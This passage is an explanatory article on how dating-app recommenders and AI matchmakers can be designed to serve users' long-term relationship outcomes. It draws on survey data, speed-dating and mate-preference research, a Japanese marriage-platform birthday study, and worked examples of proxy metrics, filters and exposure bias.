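# Aligning AI matchmaking with users' long-term relationship outcomes

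## How matchmaking systems work and what counts as success

A matchmaking system chooses which people to introduce to each other as possible partners. The matchmaker may be a relative, a paid professional, a website that compares questionnaires, or an app that shows users one profile at a time to accept or reject. Most users hope for a lasting relationship that both partners are glad to be in. Aligning the system with its users means designing it to promote such relationships. This is difficult because a dating app learns from answers and taps that take seconds, while any resulting relationship develops over years and outside the app.

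### How many couples meet online

The best-known US figure for how many couples meet online dates from 2017. *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023) asked a nationally representative sample of US adults how they had met their partners, and 3,510 people answered that summer. Quartz reported that 39% of the heterosexual couples who got together that year had met online, as had more than 60% of the same-sex couples.

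A newer survey covers far more of the world, with 6,646 partnered people across 50 countries (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, 2025). Among those whose relationships began in 2010 or later, 21% had met online, ranging from 8% in Ghana to 48% in Poland. By 2023 the share was 29% across all the countries and 50% in the United States. The US figure is uncertain because the researchers recruited only roughly 200 adults per country, including single people, so very few of the Americans can have started a relationship in 2023. They also recruited through online panels, which miss people without internet access.

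The share is lower among newlyweds. The Knot's *Real Weddings Study 2026* (2026), a survey of 10,474 US couples by a wedding-planning company, found that one-third of those who married in 2025 had met through a dating site or app, up from 27% a year earlier. The Knot surveyed its own members and counted only dating sites and apps, whereas Kowal and colleagues also counted social media. Newlyweds also met some years ago, so the survey reflects how couples met then. For American couples forming now, two-fifths to a half is a reasonable estimate.

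SSRS's *The Public and Online Dating 2026* (2026), a US poll from January, found that 37% of adults had ever used a dating site or app and 6% were currently using one. Half of those who had ever used one had been in a committed relationship with someone they met that way.

### From go-betweens to AI

For centuries, relatives, neighbours and paid go-betweens, such as the shadchan in Jewish communities and the nakōdo in Japan, introduced couples. They often knew both families and could hear afterwards how the marriage had turned out. In the United States in the middle of the twentieth century, about 30% of heterosexual couples still met through friends and 27% through relatives, according to figures cited by Kowal and colleagues. By the early twenty-first century, those shares had fallen to 20% and 7%.

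In 1959 two Stanford students used an IBM 650 computer and questionnaires to pair 49 men with 49 women for a class project. Joan Ball started a commercial computer dating service in London in 1964. A year later Harvard undergraduates launched Operation Match, which charged $3 a questionnaire and received about 90,000 of them in six months. Dating websites followed, including Match.com in 1995, eharmony (created by the clinical psychologist Neil Clark Warren) in 2000 and OkCupid in 2004. These services relied heavily on what people wrote about themselves and the partner they wanted.

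Tinder, launched in 2012, asked users for much less information. Users swipe right on a profile if they are interested and left if they are not, and two people who swipe right on each other can start a conversation. Bumble adopted the same mechanism in 2014. The important change was that the apps could now learn from thousands of swipes without asking users questions.

By the middle of the 2020s, many users had tired of swiping. Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, said in Axios' *Bumble plans a reset to lure Gen Z back* (2026) that users "feel like the swipe has degraded their love lives." Companies have responded with AI matchmakers, such as the start-up Known and Bumble's assistant Bee, that interview users and suggest a few people. In May 2026, ABC7's *Dating app Bumble is ending swipe feature, introduces AI assistant for matchmaking* (2026) reported that Bumble would remove the swipe.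 But by August, Wolfe Herd was telling analysts that Bee would not replace it, according to Sataua's *Dating apps are swiping left on the features that made them* (2026).

### One pair, from profile to marriage

Take an invented pair, Ruth, who is 34, and Imran, who is 37. Both live in Leeds and both use the same swiping app.

1. Eligible. Each falls within the other's filters for age, sex and distance. Had Ruth set her upper age limit at 36, the story would have ended here and neither would have known.
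2. Shown. Several thousand men pass Ruth's filters. A ranking algorithm puts them in order, and Imran is near enough to the top for her to reach him on a Tuesday night.
3. Liked. Ruth swipes right. She is the sender, the user who makes the first approach, and Imran is the receiver.
4. Matched. Ruth's profile comes up on Imran's screen and he likes her too. A match is a mutual like that lets two users talk, and no more than that.
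5. Messaging. Somebody has to write first. (Until August 2026 Bumble left this to the woman in heterosexual matches.) Plenty of pairs get no further. Kathryn Coduto, who studies dating apps at Boston University, told Sataua of people who never reply, people who chat and vanish, and weeks of conversation without a meeting.
6. First date. Ruth and Imran meet in a café. "Date" here always means a meeting in person.
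7. Exclusive relationship. Two months later they stop seeing other people and delete the app.
8. Engagement or marriage. The Knot found that its couples had dated for three years on average before getting engaged, and then stayed engaged for another 14 months.
9. Satisfaction years later. Ruth and Imran are still together, or they are not, and each is more or less happy about it.

A typical dating app has an almost complete record of what happens up to the messages, including every profile it showed, every swipe and the time of every reply. But "the dating was always supposed to happen offline," as Liesel Sharabi of Arizona State University told Sataua. The app has no data on how a date went unless it asks the two users or tries to guess from a phone number in their chat.

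After two users meet in person, the app's data about them can run out or mislead. Couples stop using their accounts, but so do people who gave up on the app. Long-term outcomes also take years to appear. A couple introduced in December 2026 who follow The Knot's average timeline will marry in early 2031. By then the company will have changed its ranking algorithm many times and will struggle to tell which version to credit.

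Some operators count marriages. Tokyo's government runs a dating app, and SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026) puts its tally at 285 married couples. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of people who joined and left single. Measuring satisfaction requires asking the partners. When Kowal and colleagues did this on a five-point scale, people who had met online averaged 4.20, compared with 4.28 for those who had met offline. The gap is small, and a one-time survey cannot show whether the way of meeting caused it or whether different sorts of people date online.

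### Three signals that can disagree

A matchmaker can use stated preferences, revealed preferences and relationship outcomes as guidance. A stated preference is what a person says they want in a partner, in a questionnaire, a filter or an interview. A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour, such as likes, skips and replies, suggests they want. The term comes from economics, where economists infer preferences from purchases. The relationship outcome is whether a relationship forms after people meet, how long it lasts and how satisfied each partner is.

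Suppose Ruth says when she joins that she wants a churchgoer with a degree who hopes for children. Callum meets all of these criteria, so a system that ranks men by her stated preferences will put him first. Over three months, though, she has mostly liked men with mountains in their photographs and a joke in the first sentence of their profiles. Mateusz resembles those men more than anyone else nearby does, so a system that ranks by her swipes will put him first. Ruth would be happiest at forty with Imran, who meets half her criteria and whom she nearly skipped, but both systems have little basis for ranking him first.

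Nobody can observe which partner would have made someone happiest. If Ruth settles down with Imran rather than Callum, a researcher can follow the couple for decades without observing how happy she would have been with Callum. Even with perfect follow-up, a matchmaking system would have outcomes only for pairs who got together, and would have to infer how other pairs would have fared.

Real users run into the same disagreement. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old San Franciscan who spent about 15 minutes answering questions from Known's AI voice and told it that she wanted something serious. Weeks later the app proposed a man, with a written summary of why the two might be compatible. He was not her type, and she was not keen to pay $15 to meet him. Her answers and her reaction to the man conflicted, and unless the two meet, there is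 no way to tell which was the better guide to their compatibility.

People also learn things by meeting that neither a form nor a swipe contains, such as whether they have chemistry. Marketplace's *Can AI help people find love?* (2026) quotes an entry from a spreadsheet that the AI scientist Rana el Kaliouby kept of her dates: "Shirt not ironed; no chemistry".

### Why apps optimise something else

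A ranking algorithm needs many examples of success and failure quickly, but marriages are rare and take a long time to happen. Developers therefore have the system optimise a proxy, which is a measurable quantity, such as matches or messages, used in place of the outcome users care about. According to Sataua, the apps spent more than a decade pursuing more profiles, matches and messages, on the theory that enough volume would eventually produce a date. Wolfe Herd now describes Bumble's old approach as "optimizing for swipe speed and velocity".

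Why this can fail Ruth is a matter of arithmetic. The chance that showing her a profile leads to a lasting relationship is a product:

P(lasting relationship) = P(match) × P(date, given a match) × P(lasting relationship, given a date)

An algorithm that maximises matches attends only to the first factor. With invented numbers for two of the men:

| | Match | Date, given a match | Lasting relationship, given a date | All three together |
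|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mateusz | 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.06% |
| Imran | 10% | 40% | 10% | 0.40% |

The system ranks Mateusz first because he is three times as likely as Imran to produce a match, even though Imran is nearly seven times as likely to produce the outcome Ruth wants. Using matches as a proxy would do no harm if the three factors rose and fell together, but experiments are needed to show how closely they do. A more powerful optimiser increases the danger because it is better at finding the profiles that score highest on the proxy, including those that score highly for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

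Proxies can also rise without users benefiting. A three-week chat that ends without a date produces more messages than one that leads to coffee on the third day. Some proxies also fall when the system succeeds. "A success story for a dating app is ultimately deleting it," Coduto told Sataua, but retention, the share of users who remain active on a platform over a period, falls when two users become a couple and leave.

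A designer can measure success by counting dates or couples instead of matches. These later outcomes are closer to what users care about, but they provide fewer cases to learn from and take longer to observe. Even marriage is a proxy, since people can be unhappily married.

### The recommended person also chooses

Dating apps recommend people to people, a task that researchers call reciprocal recommendation. A recommendation succeeds only if both people are interested, whereas a streaming service has to consider only the viewer's taste. Showing Ruth a man she would like doesn't help if he would swipe left on her. Popular users can also answer only so many messages, while a million people can watch the same film on the same night.

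The other person in a recommended match can also be harmed. Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026) describes Maia Haworth, a 27-year-old in Chicago who met a man through the app Hinge. He was shorter than he had said and had no job, although his profile listed one. She began to feel unsafe when he mentioned that he had taken ketamine earlier. A system that counts matches, or even dates, would record that introduction as a success. Her worry is common. In the SSRS poll, 43% of US adults thought it was not too safe, or not at all safe, to meet someone from a dating site or app in person. A system that scores an introduction by one user's satisfaction omits the other person's experience.

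### Users want different things

Not all users want what Ruth wants. SSRS asked people who had used a dating site or app for their main reason, and 58% said it was to find an exclusive romantic partner. Another 20% wanted something fun or interesting to do, 8% casual sex, 4% platonic company, 4% a boost to their self-esteem and 3% non-exclusive partners. The 1% who wanted to cheat on a partner would, if they succeeded, harm someone who may not be on the app. Many were answering from memory, since 44% had last used an app more than five years before.

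An app that optimised for marriage would therefore be pursuing a goal that four in ten users did not mainly come for. Users who wanted fun may get all the benefit they came for from an evening of swiping, so time spent in the app is a fair measure of success for them, though it was a poor proxy in Ruth's case. Differences in goals also matter within a pair. If one person wants a husband and the other wants a casual relationship, the introduction will disappoint at least one of them, however well they get on.

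A matchmaking service can try to address this by asking people what they are looking for, as Known did with Lansley, but their answers are still stated preferences. People may adjust their answers if they expect a possible partner to read them, and someone who joined looking for something casual can change their mind after a few dates.

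## What people say they want in a partner

Matchmaking services usually collect stated preferences as filters or questionnaire answers. The user sets a filter, such as an age range or maximum distance, and the system removes everyone outside it. It then uses the questionnaire answers to score and rank the remaining people.

### From answers to a candidate pool

A system that asks about several traits needs a rule for combining the answers. Conroy-Beam and Buss (2016), in *How Are Mate Preferences Linked with Actual Mate Selection?*, compare several such rules. A linear rule multiplies each of a candidate's traits by the weight the user gives it and adds up the results. A threshold rule requires the candidate to fall within an acceptable range on each trait. A Euclidean rule treats the user's ideal and every candidate as points in a space with one dimension per trait, and favours the candidate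 at the shortest straight-line distance from the ideal:

distance = √[(p₁ − t₁)² + (p₂ − t₂)² + …]

Here p is the level of a trait that the user would ideally like and t is the candidate's level.

Suppose Ruth's ideal man scores 5 for religiousness, 4 for ambition and 4 for sociability, on scales from 1 to 7. The linear scores below use these numbers as weights.

| | Religious | Ambitious | Sociable | Linear score | Religious: 5 or more? | Distance from ideal |
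|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callum | 7 | 7 | 4 | 79 | Yes | 3.6 |
| Imran | 4 | 4 | 5 | 56 | No | 1.4 |

The linear rule ranks Callum first because more of a valued trait always raises the score. The Euclidean rule ranks Imran first because Callum is much more ambitious than Ruth wants. A threshold on religiousness excludes Imran. Ruth gave the same answers each time, so the designer's choice of rule determined whom she would meet.

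Some answers barely help to tell candidates apart because almost everyone gives them. In *Relational Consensus and Gendered Differentiation*, Li, Yu and Hu (2026) analysed a survey of 4,704 Chinese undergraduates, who ranked their top three partner criteria from a list of 17. Qualities that help sustain a relationship, such as shared values, personality and responsibility, made up 82.4% of first choices. The researchers point out that people can name such qualities in advance more easily than they can predict physical attraction, which may depend on the particular person and how an encounter unfolds.

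### What happens when people meet

In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited* (2008), Eastwick and Finkel used speed dating to test whether people's ideals predict whom they like. They recruited 163 undergraduates at Northwestern University. Six to 13 days before the event, each student rated how important physical attractiveness, earning prospects and a personable character were in an ideal partner, and how much each would matter when deciding whether to see a speed date again.

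The students then attended one of seven events, where each had nine to 13 four-minute dates. After each date, they rated the other person's traits and how much they desired that person. The events produced 206 matches. For the next month, students who joined the follow-up received a questionnaire every three days about their matches and anyone else who interested them.

When stating their preferences, men rated attractiveness as more important than women did, by about half a standard deviation, and women rated earning prospects as more important than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation. But when the students judged people they had met, the researchers found no difference between men and women in how strongly either trait predicted romantic interest. Students who had rated looks as especially important were also not reliably more swayed by looks at the event than students who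 had not.

Eastwick and Finkel offer two explanations. People may lack insight into what attracts them and answer with a plausible theory instead, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued about everyday judgments in 1977. Or they may fill in a questionnaire calmly and fail to foresee what they will want once they feel attracted to someone. A matchmaking service might address the second problem by asking again after a date, but adding more questions will not help if people lack insight.

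The experiment was limited to students, who were 19.6 years old on average, and to four-minute meetings, which are long enough to judge someone's looks but hardly their dependability. *The Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preferences* (2014), by Eastwick, Luchies and colleagues, went beyond students and first meetings. It pooled studies in which people evaluated partners they had actually met. Physical attractiveness correlated with those evaluations at about .40 and earning prospects at about .10, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. Neither figure differed reliably between men and women.

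Men tend to say they want a younger partner, and women an older one. *No Gender Differences in Attraction to Young Partners* (2025), by Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues, examined about 4,500 blind dates arranged by a matchmaking company. After the dates, both men and women were slightly more attracted to younger partners, and this preference was no stronger in men than in women.

### Scoring fit across many traits

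These studies mostly test one trait at a time, but a partner might fit someone's ideals as a whole. Researchers can score that fit by correlating a person's ideal ratings for a list of traits with the partner's ratings on the same traits. Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, call this the raw pattern metric. In earlier studies, its correlation with relationship satisfaction was usually between .20 and .40.

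The raw score has a serious flaw. Almost everyone wants a kind partner, so a kind partner will fit almost everyone's ideals. People are also happier with partners they see as having good traits. A high raw score may therefore reflect only the partner's general appeal, rather than a particular fit with one person's ideals.

The corrected pattern metric removes this effect by subtracting the sample's average from every rating before calculating the correlation. Suppose Ruth rates kindness, adventurousness and wealth at 6, 5 and 2 in an ideal partner, and the average person rates them at 6, 4 and 3. She is unusual in wanting more adventure and less money. Imran scores 6, 3 and 4 on the same traits, and the average man scores 5, 4 and 3. The raw correlation between Ruth's ideals and Imran's traits is .42, which looks like a fair match. After the correction it is −.87, because Imran is less adventurous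 and wealthier than most men, the opposite of what sets Ruth's wishes apart. (Real studies use many more traits, so their scores are less extreme.)

A third test, the level metric, checks whether a trait matters more to people who say they want it. If stated preferences work as users expect, a funny partner should please someone who asked for humour more than someone who did not.

Eastwick and colleagues committed in advance to reporting all of these measures, then applied them to 10,358 people in 43 countries, some with partners and some single. Across 35 traits, the corrected score predicted how positively people evaluated a partner with an effect of .19. This fell to .11 once the researchers accounted for how well the partner fitted the ideals people share. For single traits, the average effect on the level metric was only .04.

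So stated preferences carry some information, but not much. If both measures follow a bell curve, an effect of .19 means that of two people picked at random, the one whose partner better fits their stated preferences will also feel more positive about that partner roughly 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A dating app might do worse, since researchers usually ask participants to rate their partner's traits themselves, while an app has to rely on what strangers write in their profiles.

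The same study compared what people said mattered to them with what predicted their evaluations. Both men and women underestimated how much attractiveness mattered to them, and women did so more. Men also underestimated the importance of earning potential, while women overestimated it. A system that relied on these stated preferences would match women with too many high earners and too few men they found attractive.

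### Evidence that people get what they ask for

Other researchers think speed-dating studies underrate stated preferences. Li, Yong and colleagues argue in *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages* that events for students and professionals may include few unattractive women or low-status men, so a preference that mainly rules such people out would have little effect there. Once researchers correct for this, "people do indeed make choices closer to what they ideally want," co-author Sng said in ASU News' *Do men and women really look for different things*. On this view, stated preferences could be useful for setting a minimum even if they are poor at ranking the people who meet it.

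Daniel Conroy-Beam and David Buss argue that looking at traits separately misses how people combine them. In their computer simulation, 700 agents each chose mates using one of seven rules and passed that rule on to their offspring. After 200 generations, the most common rule in all 50 runs was the Euclidean rule, which picks the candidate whose traits are closest overall to the agent's preferences. This shows that the rule can work under the model's assumptions, including that agents see every candidate's traits perfectly, but not that people use it.

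Conroy-Beam and Buss then examined 107 newlywed couples. They compared the personality each person wanted in a partner with the spouse's personality, as rated by both members of the couple and two interviewers. On average, the spouse was closer to the person's ideal than 61% of the other possible partners in the sample. Choosing at random would give 50%, and the figure for simulated agents using the Euclidean rule was 87%. The researchers suggest that personality alone may not matter enough for people to hold out for a close fit.

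In a larger study with a stronger result, *Contrasting Computational Models of Mate Preference Integration Across 45 Countries*, Conroy-Beam, Buss and colleagues (2019) asked 14,487 people about their ideal partner's kindness, intelligence, health, attractiveness and financial prospects, and about their actual partner if they had one. In every country, people's partners were fairly close to their ideals. People with more of what others wanted set higher standards and had partners who came closer to meeting them. The researchers also simulated eight mating markets. The one that best resembled the human data was the one where people chose partners by the Euclidean distance between a potential partner's traits and their ideal.

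But Eastwick and colleagues object that Euclidean distances have the same flaw as the raw pattern metric. If most people want kind, healthy partners and most people describe their partners as kind and healthy, the distances will be short for almost any couple.

These people had also stated their ideals after finding a partner. Someone who marries a quiet man may come to think that quiet men are best. Conroy-Beam and colleagues tested this by simulating agents that paired at random and then changed their preferences to match their partners. The simulation reproduced the close average fit, but not the tendency of more desirable people to get more of what they wanted. Adjustment after the fact therefore probably does not explain all of the fit, though it could explain part of it.

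Data from the Chinese dating site Baihe avoid this problem, because users entered their preferences when they registered. In *Potentials-Attract or Likes-Attract in Human Mate Choice in China*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2013) studied 590 couples who had met through the site and correlated each person's stated preferences with their partner's traits.

| | Age | Height | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
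| Women's preference and partner's trait | .42 | .19 | .12 | .27 |
| Men's preference and partner's trait | .44 | .21 | .24 | .23 |

All eight correlations are positive, and those for age are far stronger than any in the speed-dating results. However, people mostly asked for partners like themselves. A woman's own age explained 58% of the variation in the age she asked for, and couples were close in age too. People who socialize mainly with others their own age would show the same correlation even if they ignored their stated preferences.

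He and colleagues could also include only couples who had reported their success to the site, and they did not measure how happy those couples were. Their results support using stated preferences to predict who will pair up with whom, but do not show whether a closer fit makes for a better relationship. The best evidence on that is the small effect in the 43-country study. Eastwick and colleagues found effects of similar size among partnered people who had stated their ideals before the relationship began, so the effect does not seem to come from people adjusting their ideals afterwards.

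### How ideals change over 13 years

An accurate answer about what someone wants in a partner can go out of date. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* (Driebe, Stern and colleagues, 2023) followed up participants in a 2006 Berlin speed-dating study, all of whom were single at the time. About 13 years later, 204 of them again rated 58 characteristics of an ideal partner. By then they were 46 on average, and 64% were in a relationship.

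The average correlation between someone's earlier and later position on a given preference, relative to other people, was .42, so those who had cared more than others about a partner's status in 2006 still tended to do so, but with many exceptions. The whole profile of a person's ideals was more stable, at .73, partly because nearly everyone shares some preferences. After correcting for those, Driebe and colleagues found a correlation of .53.

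Much of the change in people's ideals may happen early. In previous studies, the correlation between earlier and later ratings was about .85 after three weeks, .65 after five months and between .35 and .51 after three years. Some of the apparent change is probably inconsistency in how people fill in questionnaires, since few people can have revised their ideals within three weeks.

Some changes followed people's circumstances, such as status and resources becoming more important with age and parenthood. Participants had only slight insight into how their ideals had changed, with an average correlation of .20 between perceived and actual change. An app that waits for users to update their answers will therefore miss many changes, and would do better to repeat the questions from time to time.

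### A birthday on a Japanese marriage platform

Filters are harder to study than questionnaires because researchers rarely know who was filtered out. In *Happy Birthday?*, Otani (2026) had unusually complete data from IBJ, a Japanese marriage platform where professional matchmakers oversee members' progress. IBJ checks members' ages, incomes and education against official documents. In 2024, engagements across its services were equivalent to about 3.4% of Japanese marriages.

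A member sends someone a request for an omiai, a formal first meeting. If the receiver accepts, the two meet in person or by video. They may then agree to date non-exclusively, later become exclusive, and get engaged. IBJ records each step, so Otani could follow a request through to an accepted proposal.

About 99% of members' saved searches included an age range. Women filtered by income in 77% of their saved searches, compared with 10% for men. Women also filtered by height and education more often than men did.

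Members had separately told IBJ which ages they would accept. For about 71% of them, this range contained the typical range in their saved searches, while only about 12% had searched more widely than they had said. Many members evidently say they would accept some ages that they leave out of their searches.

Otani used the stated ranges to calculate each member's real pool of possible partners. Counting all active members of the opposite sex overstated the pool by 32.5% for men and 33.9% for women, because about a quarter of those people had set age ranges that excluded the member. Around 89% of men had age and income ranges that included a woman of about 30, but only 48% had ranges that included a woman of 50.

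Otani used birthdays to measure the effect of an age label, because a member's displayed age goes up by one year overnight while their income, education and photographs stay the same. Otani divided each month into three parts and compared the same member over the nine parts before the birthday and the nine after it, roughly three months each way, leaving out the part that contained the birthday. The analysis of requests also adjusted for calendar year, the regular rise and fall of activity within each month, and length of membership, since newcomers get a burst of attention.

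A birthday changes which searches a member appears in. For example, a woman who turns 35 drops out of searches by men whose upper age limit is 34 and enters searches by men whose lower limit is 35. The pool of potential partners shrank by 8.3% for women turning 36, the largest fall at any age, and grew by 6.5% for women turning 25. For men, the largest increase was 10.7%, at 30, and the largest decrease was 8.1%, at 41.

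Women turning 35 received about as many requests as before, if anything slightly more, but from different men. In each third of a month, they received about 0.5 more requests from older men and about 0.1 fewer from younger men. All these men had stated age ranges that included the women both before and after the birthday, so those limits cannot explain the change. The men may have preferred women closer to their own age, or the platform, which lets members sort searches by age, may have shown the women to different men, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

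Among women who had received the original request, accepted proposals fell after the birthday at nine of the ten ages from 31 to 40. The largest drop, about 22%, was at 35. Most of the decline occurred before couples met. Meetings per request fell by about 17%, but couples who met were as likely as before to continue. The birthday seems to have changed who met whom, with little effect on how the meetings went. Part of the reason for the decline is that requests from older men, which had become more common, were less likely to lead to dating.

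Otani also estimated how many proposals would have followed if the pre-birthday pattern had continued. For women in their thirties who had received the request, there would have been 1,066 proposals instead of 944 (12.9% more). For men in their thirties, there would have been 739 instead of 792 (6.7% fewer). In the women's group, 21.9% of proposals would have involved a younger man, instead of 17.1%.

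These figures are weaker evidence than the ones for requests. Proposals are rare, and when each age is considered separately, the fall for women was statistically clear only at 35 and 36. The comparison also does not adjust for members gradually losing momentum, which could lower proposals after any point in time. However, men showed no similar fall across most of their thirties, and a general loss of momentum should have affected them too. The estimate cannot be used to predict what would happen if IBJ hid everyone's age, because members would then search and choose differently. IBJ's members are also older and more educated than typical Japanese couples, and they pay substantial fees to find a spouse.

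### Why a filter differs from a preference

Ruth may prefer men under 36 and still be delighted by a man of 37 who makes her laugh, because a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. Turning her preference into a filter removes this trade-off and excludes a man of 37 just as it excludes a man of 70.

The IBJ data suggest that many age limits are rough guesses. Women gained noticeably more requests from newly eligible men when they turned 30, 35 or 40 than at the ages on either side, as would happen if men set their lower limits at round numbers. Women lost the most requests from passing men's upper limits at 36, just above a limit of 35. Most of the men who set that limit presumably feel the same about women of 35 and 36, but they had to enter a number and 35 was convenient.

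Filters also compound. If a user sets four filters on unrelated traits and each admits half of the candidates, one in 16 remains. If the candidates' own filters are equally strict, the share falls to one in 256.

A filter also prevents the system from collecting evidence that the filter is wrong. If Ruth says she wants a churchgoer but keeps liking men who never go to church, a ranking algorithm can adjust its recommendations. But if she sets her upper age limit at 36, the app never shows her anyone older, so it never collects a swipe that could contradict that limit.

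Some limits should be absolute. A person who is certain about wanting children has good reason to exclude people who are certain they don't, and nobody should have to explain why they won't date someone. A designer can ask users which limits are firm, and rank people who fall outside the other limits lower instead of removing them. The app could also show how many people each limit excludes, so that someone setting a maximum age of 35 could see how many more people a maximum of 37 would include. This leaves the decision with the user, which is safer than quietly ignoring their limit because of average results from other people.

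People excluded by a filter don't have that choice. A woman on IBJ who turns 36 falls outside the age range set by men who might have liked her, and she can't find out who they were.

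## What swipes and messages reveal

A dating app records how its users respond to some profiles and uses those records to predict how they will respond to others.

### How a recommender learns from likes

The app starts by logging each profile Ruth looks at. It records her details, the man's details and what she did, such as liking him, skipping him or opening his full profile. Some apps also log what happens later. The Dutch app Breeze sends matched users straight on a date, without messaging first. Its recommender uses data on whether people went on their dates, according to Breeze's description of the system, updated in November 2026.

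The system then fits a formula that predicts the chance of a like. A simple choice is the logistic formula:

P(like) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − c))

Here u is the profile's appeal to this user, which the system estimates by adding points for the profile's features, and c is the user's bar. Suppose the system gives 1.5 points for mountains in a photograph and 1 point for an opening joke, and puts Ruth's bar at 2. Mateusz has both features, so his predicted chance of a like is 62%. Imran has only the joke and gets 27%, and Callum has neither and gets 12%. Modern systems use far more features. Breeze converts a profile's text and photographs into a string of numbers, then compares it with the average of the profiles the user has accepted before.

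Breeze then ranks people by the chance of a match. A match takes two likes, so Breeze also estimates the chance that the other person will like the user, and multiplies it by the chance that the user will like them. If Mateusz has a 48% chance of liking the user and Imran has a 37% chance, the chance of a match is 30% with Mateusz and 10% with Imran, so Breeze ranks Mateusz first.

Ruth then responds to the profiles near the top, and the system logs her responses, retrains on them, and ranks again. It never gets her response to the profiles it ranked too low for her to reach.

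### Why "never shown" can look like "not wanted"

Suppose Ruth doesn't care about mountains, and would like 30% of the men who have them in their photographs and 30% of the men who don't. In her first session she sees ten men from each group, and happens to like four with mountains and two without. From then on, the system puts men with mountain photographs first. Over the next few weeks it shows her only men from that group, 200 more in all, and she likes 60 of them.

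| | Shown | Liked | Share liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 210 | 64 | 30% |
| No mountains | 10 | 2 | 20% |

The estimate for mountain men started too high, at 40%, and more data brought it down to the correct figure. The estimate for the other men started too low and stayed there because the system stopped showing them. A recommender that always shows the options it currently rates highest will correct its overestimates but can keep an underestimate indefinitely.

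The error is larger if the developer counts likes without recording which profiles the app displayed. Mountain men received 64 of Ruth's 66 likes, which looks like an overwhelming preference. But a like can enter the log only if the app shows the profile first:

P(logged like) = P(shown) × P(like, given shown)

A model that treats every man Ruth didn't like as a rejection has exposure bias. It learns the product on the left, but what she wants depends only on the last term.

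Swipes and messages are biased by the ranking, which decides which profiles users can respond to. Developers can reduce this bias by logging every profile shown and occasionally showing profiles at random. They can also give more weight to responses to profiles that the ranking rarely shows. If a kind of profile had a one in ten chance of appearing, each response to it would count ten times. Weighting can't correct for profiles that had no chance of appearing, such as those outside a user's filters. Showing random profiles also means that users will spend time on more people they don't like.

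### Preferences estimated from first contacts

Researchers can avoid part of this problem if they know which profiles each user viewed. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, had second-by-second logs for 3,004 men and 2,783 women on a US dating site, covering three and a half months in 2003. If a user viewed two profiles and e-mailed only one of the two people, they assumed that the user preferred that person, and they fitted a logistic formula like the one above. Profiles the user never opened did not count as rejections. Users still chose which profiles to open from a list of search results, so some selection remains.

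The researchers tested their estimates by using them to predict who would pair up, then comparing the predictions with pairs who had exchanged contact details or written something like "let's meet". The predicted couples resembled the actual ones in how closely partners matched on age, looks, income, education and ethnicity. Because the estimates came only from first e-mails, this is good evidence that early behaviour carries information about who will agree to meet. However, the logs don't show what happened after that, and the site was unlike a swiping app, since only 27.5% of its users had posted a photograph.

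A first e-mail may also reflect a person's chances as well as their taste. If writing costs k, rejection costs r, and the other person will accept with probability P, then it is worth writing only if

U ≥ v − r + (k + r)/P

where U is the value of the match and v the value of continuing to search. Take a man for whom v is 5, k is 0.1 and r is 0.4. He will write to a woman who has a 50% chance of accepting if he values the match at 5.6 or more. If her chance of accepting is 5%, the match must be worth 14.6. He may therefore skip the woman he likes best, and a recommender would record that she is not his type.

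Hitsch and his co-authors tested for this in a companion paper, *What makes you click?* (2010), and found no evidence of it. They had expected this result because online daters can paste the same message into many e-mails, and rejection is anonymous and routine. On their site, 71% of men's first e-mails and 56% of women's received no reply.

### Pursuing more desirable people

Bruch and Newman (2018), in *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets*, analysed a month of messages between heterosexual users in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle. They ranked the men and women in each city with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages. People score higher when they receive more first messages, and messages from popular senders count for more.

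On average, men wrote to women ranked 26% higher than themselves, and women wrote to men ranked 23% higher. For a man in the middle of the men's ranking, that would mean writing to women ranked above about three-quarters of the women in his city. But users most often contacted people of roughly their own rank, so most seem to have had some idea of where they stood.

Users were less likely to get a reply when they messaged people more desirable than themselves. Men were more than twice as likely to hear back from women ranked below them as from women ranked above them, and the reply rate from higher-ranked women never exceeded 21%. Users wrote longer messages to more desirable people, sometimes twice as long, but this made little difference to their chance of a reply.

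A recommender that learns only from first approaches will therefore direct users towards people who probably won't answer. It also adds to crowding, where the app directs too many users to the same few people. The most popular person in the study, a 30-year-old woman in New York, received 1,504 first messages in the month, about one every half hour.

How desirable a partner someone pursues depends partly on temperament. Wu, Molden and Eastwick (2025), in *Promotion‐ or Prevention‐Focused Self‐Evaluation*, followed 208 students for seven months and observed 187 people at speed-dating events. People who were more concerned with avoiding losses rated themselves too low and pursued less desirable partners, while people focused on advancement rated themselves too high and pursued more desirable ones. In the speed-dating study, this pattern held after the researchers accounted for how desirable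 the other daters found each person. If a timid user likes only people who seem attainable, an algorithm will treat those likes as the user's real preferences and show more people like them.

### How the number of profiles changes the answer

A user's response to the same person can also depend on how many others the user has seen. In *There Are Plenty of Fish in the Sea*, D'Angelo and Toma (2017) had undergraduates choose a potential date from either six or 24 online profiles. A week later, those who had chosen from 24 were less satisfied with their choice and more likely to change it. The least satisfied were those who had 24 options and were allowed to change their minds, much like someone on a swiping app.

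In *A Rejection Mind-Set*, Pronk and Denissen (2020) ran three studies in which people accepted or rejected a series of potential partners. The chance of acceptance fell by 27% on average from the first profile to the last. As they went on, participants became less satisfied with the pictures and less hopeful about their own success.

Because users tire as they swipe, a skip late in a session is weaker evidence about the profile than a skip at the start. This effect is hard to detect in an app's own logs because the app shows its highest-ranked profiles first, so acceptance would fall even if nobody tired. Showing profiles in random order would separate the two causes. The app could then account for a profile's position when it learns from a skip, or show fewer profiles.

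### A user with two selves

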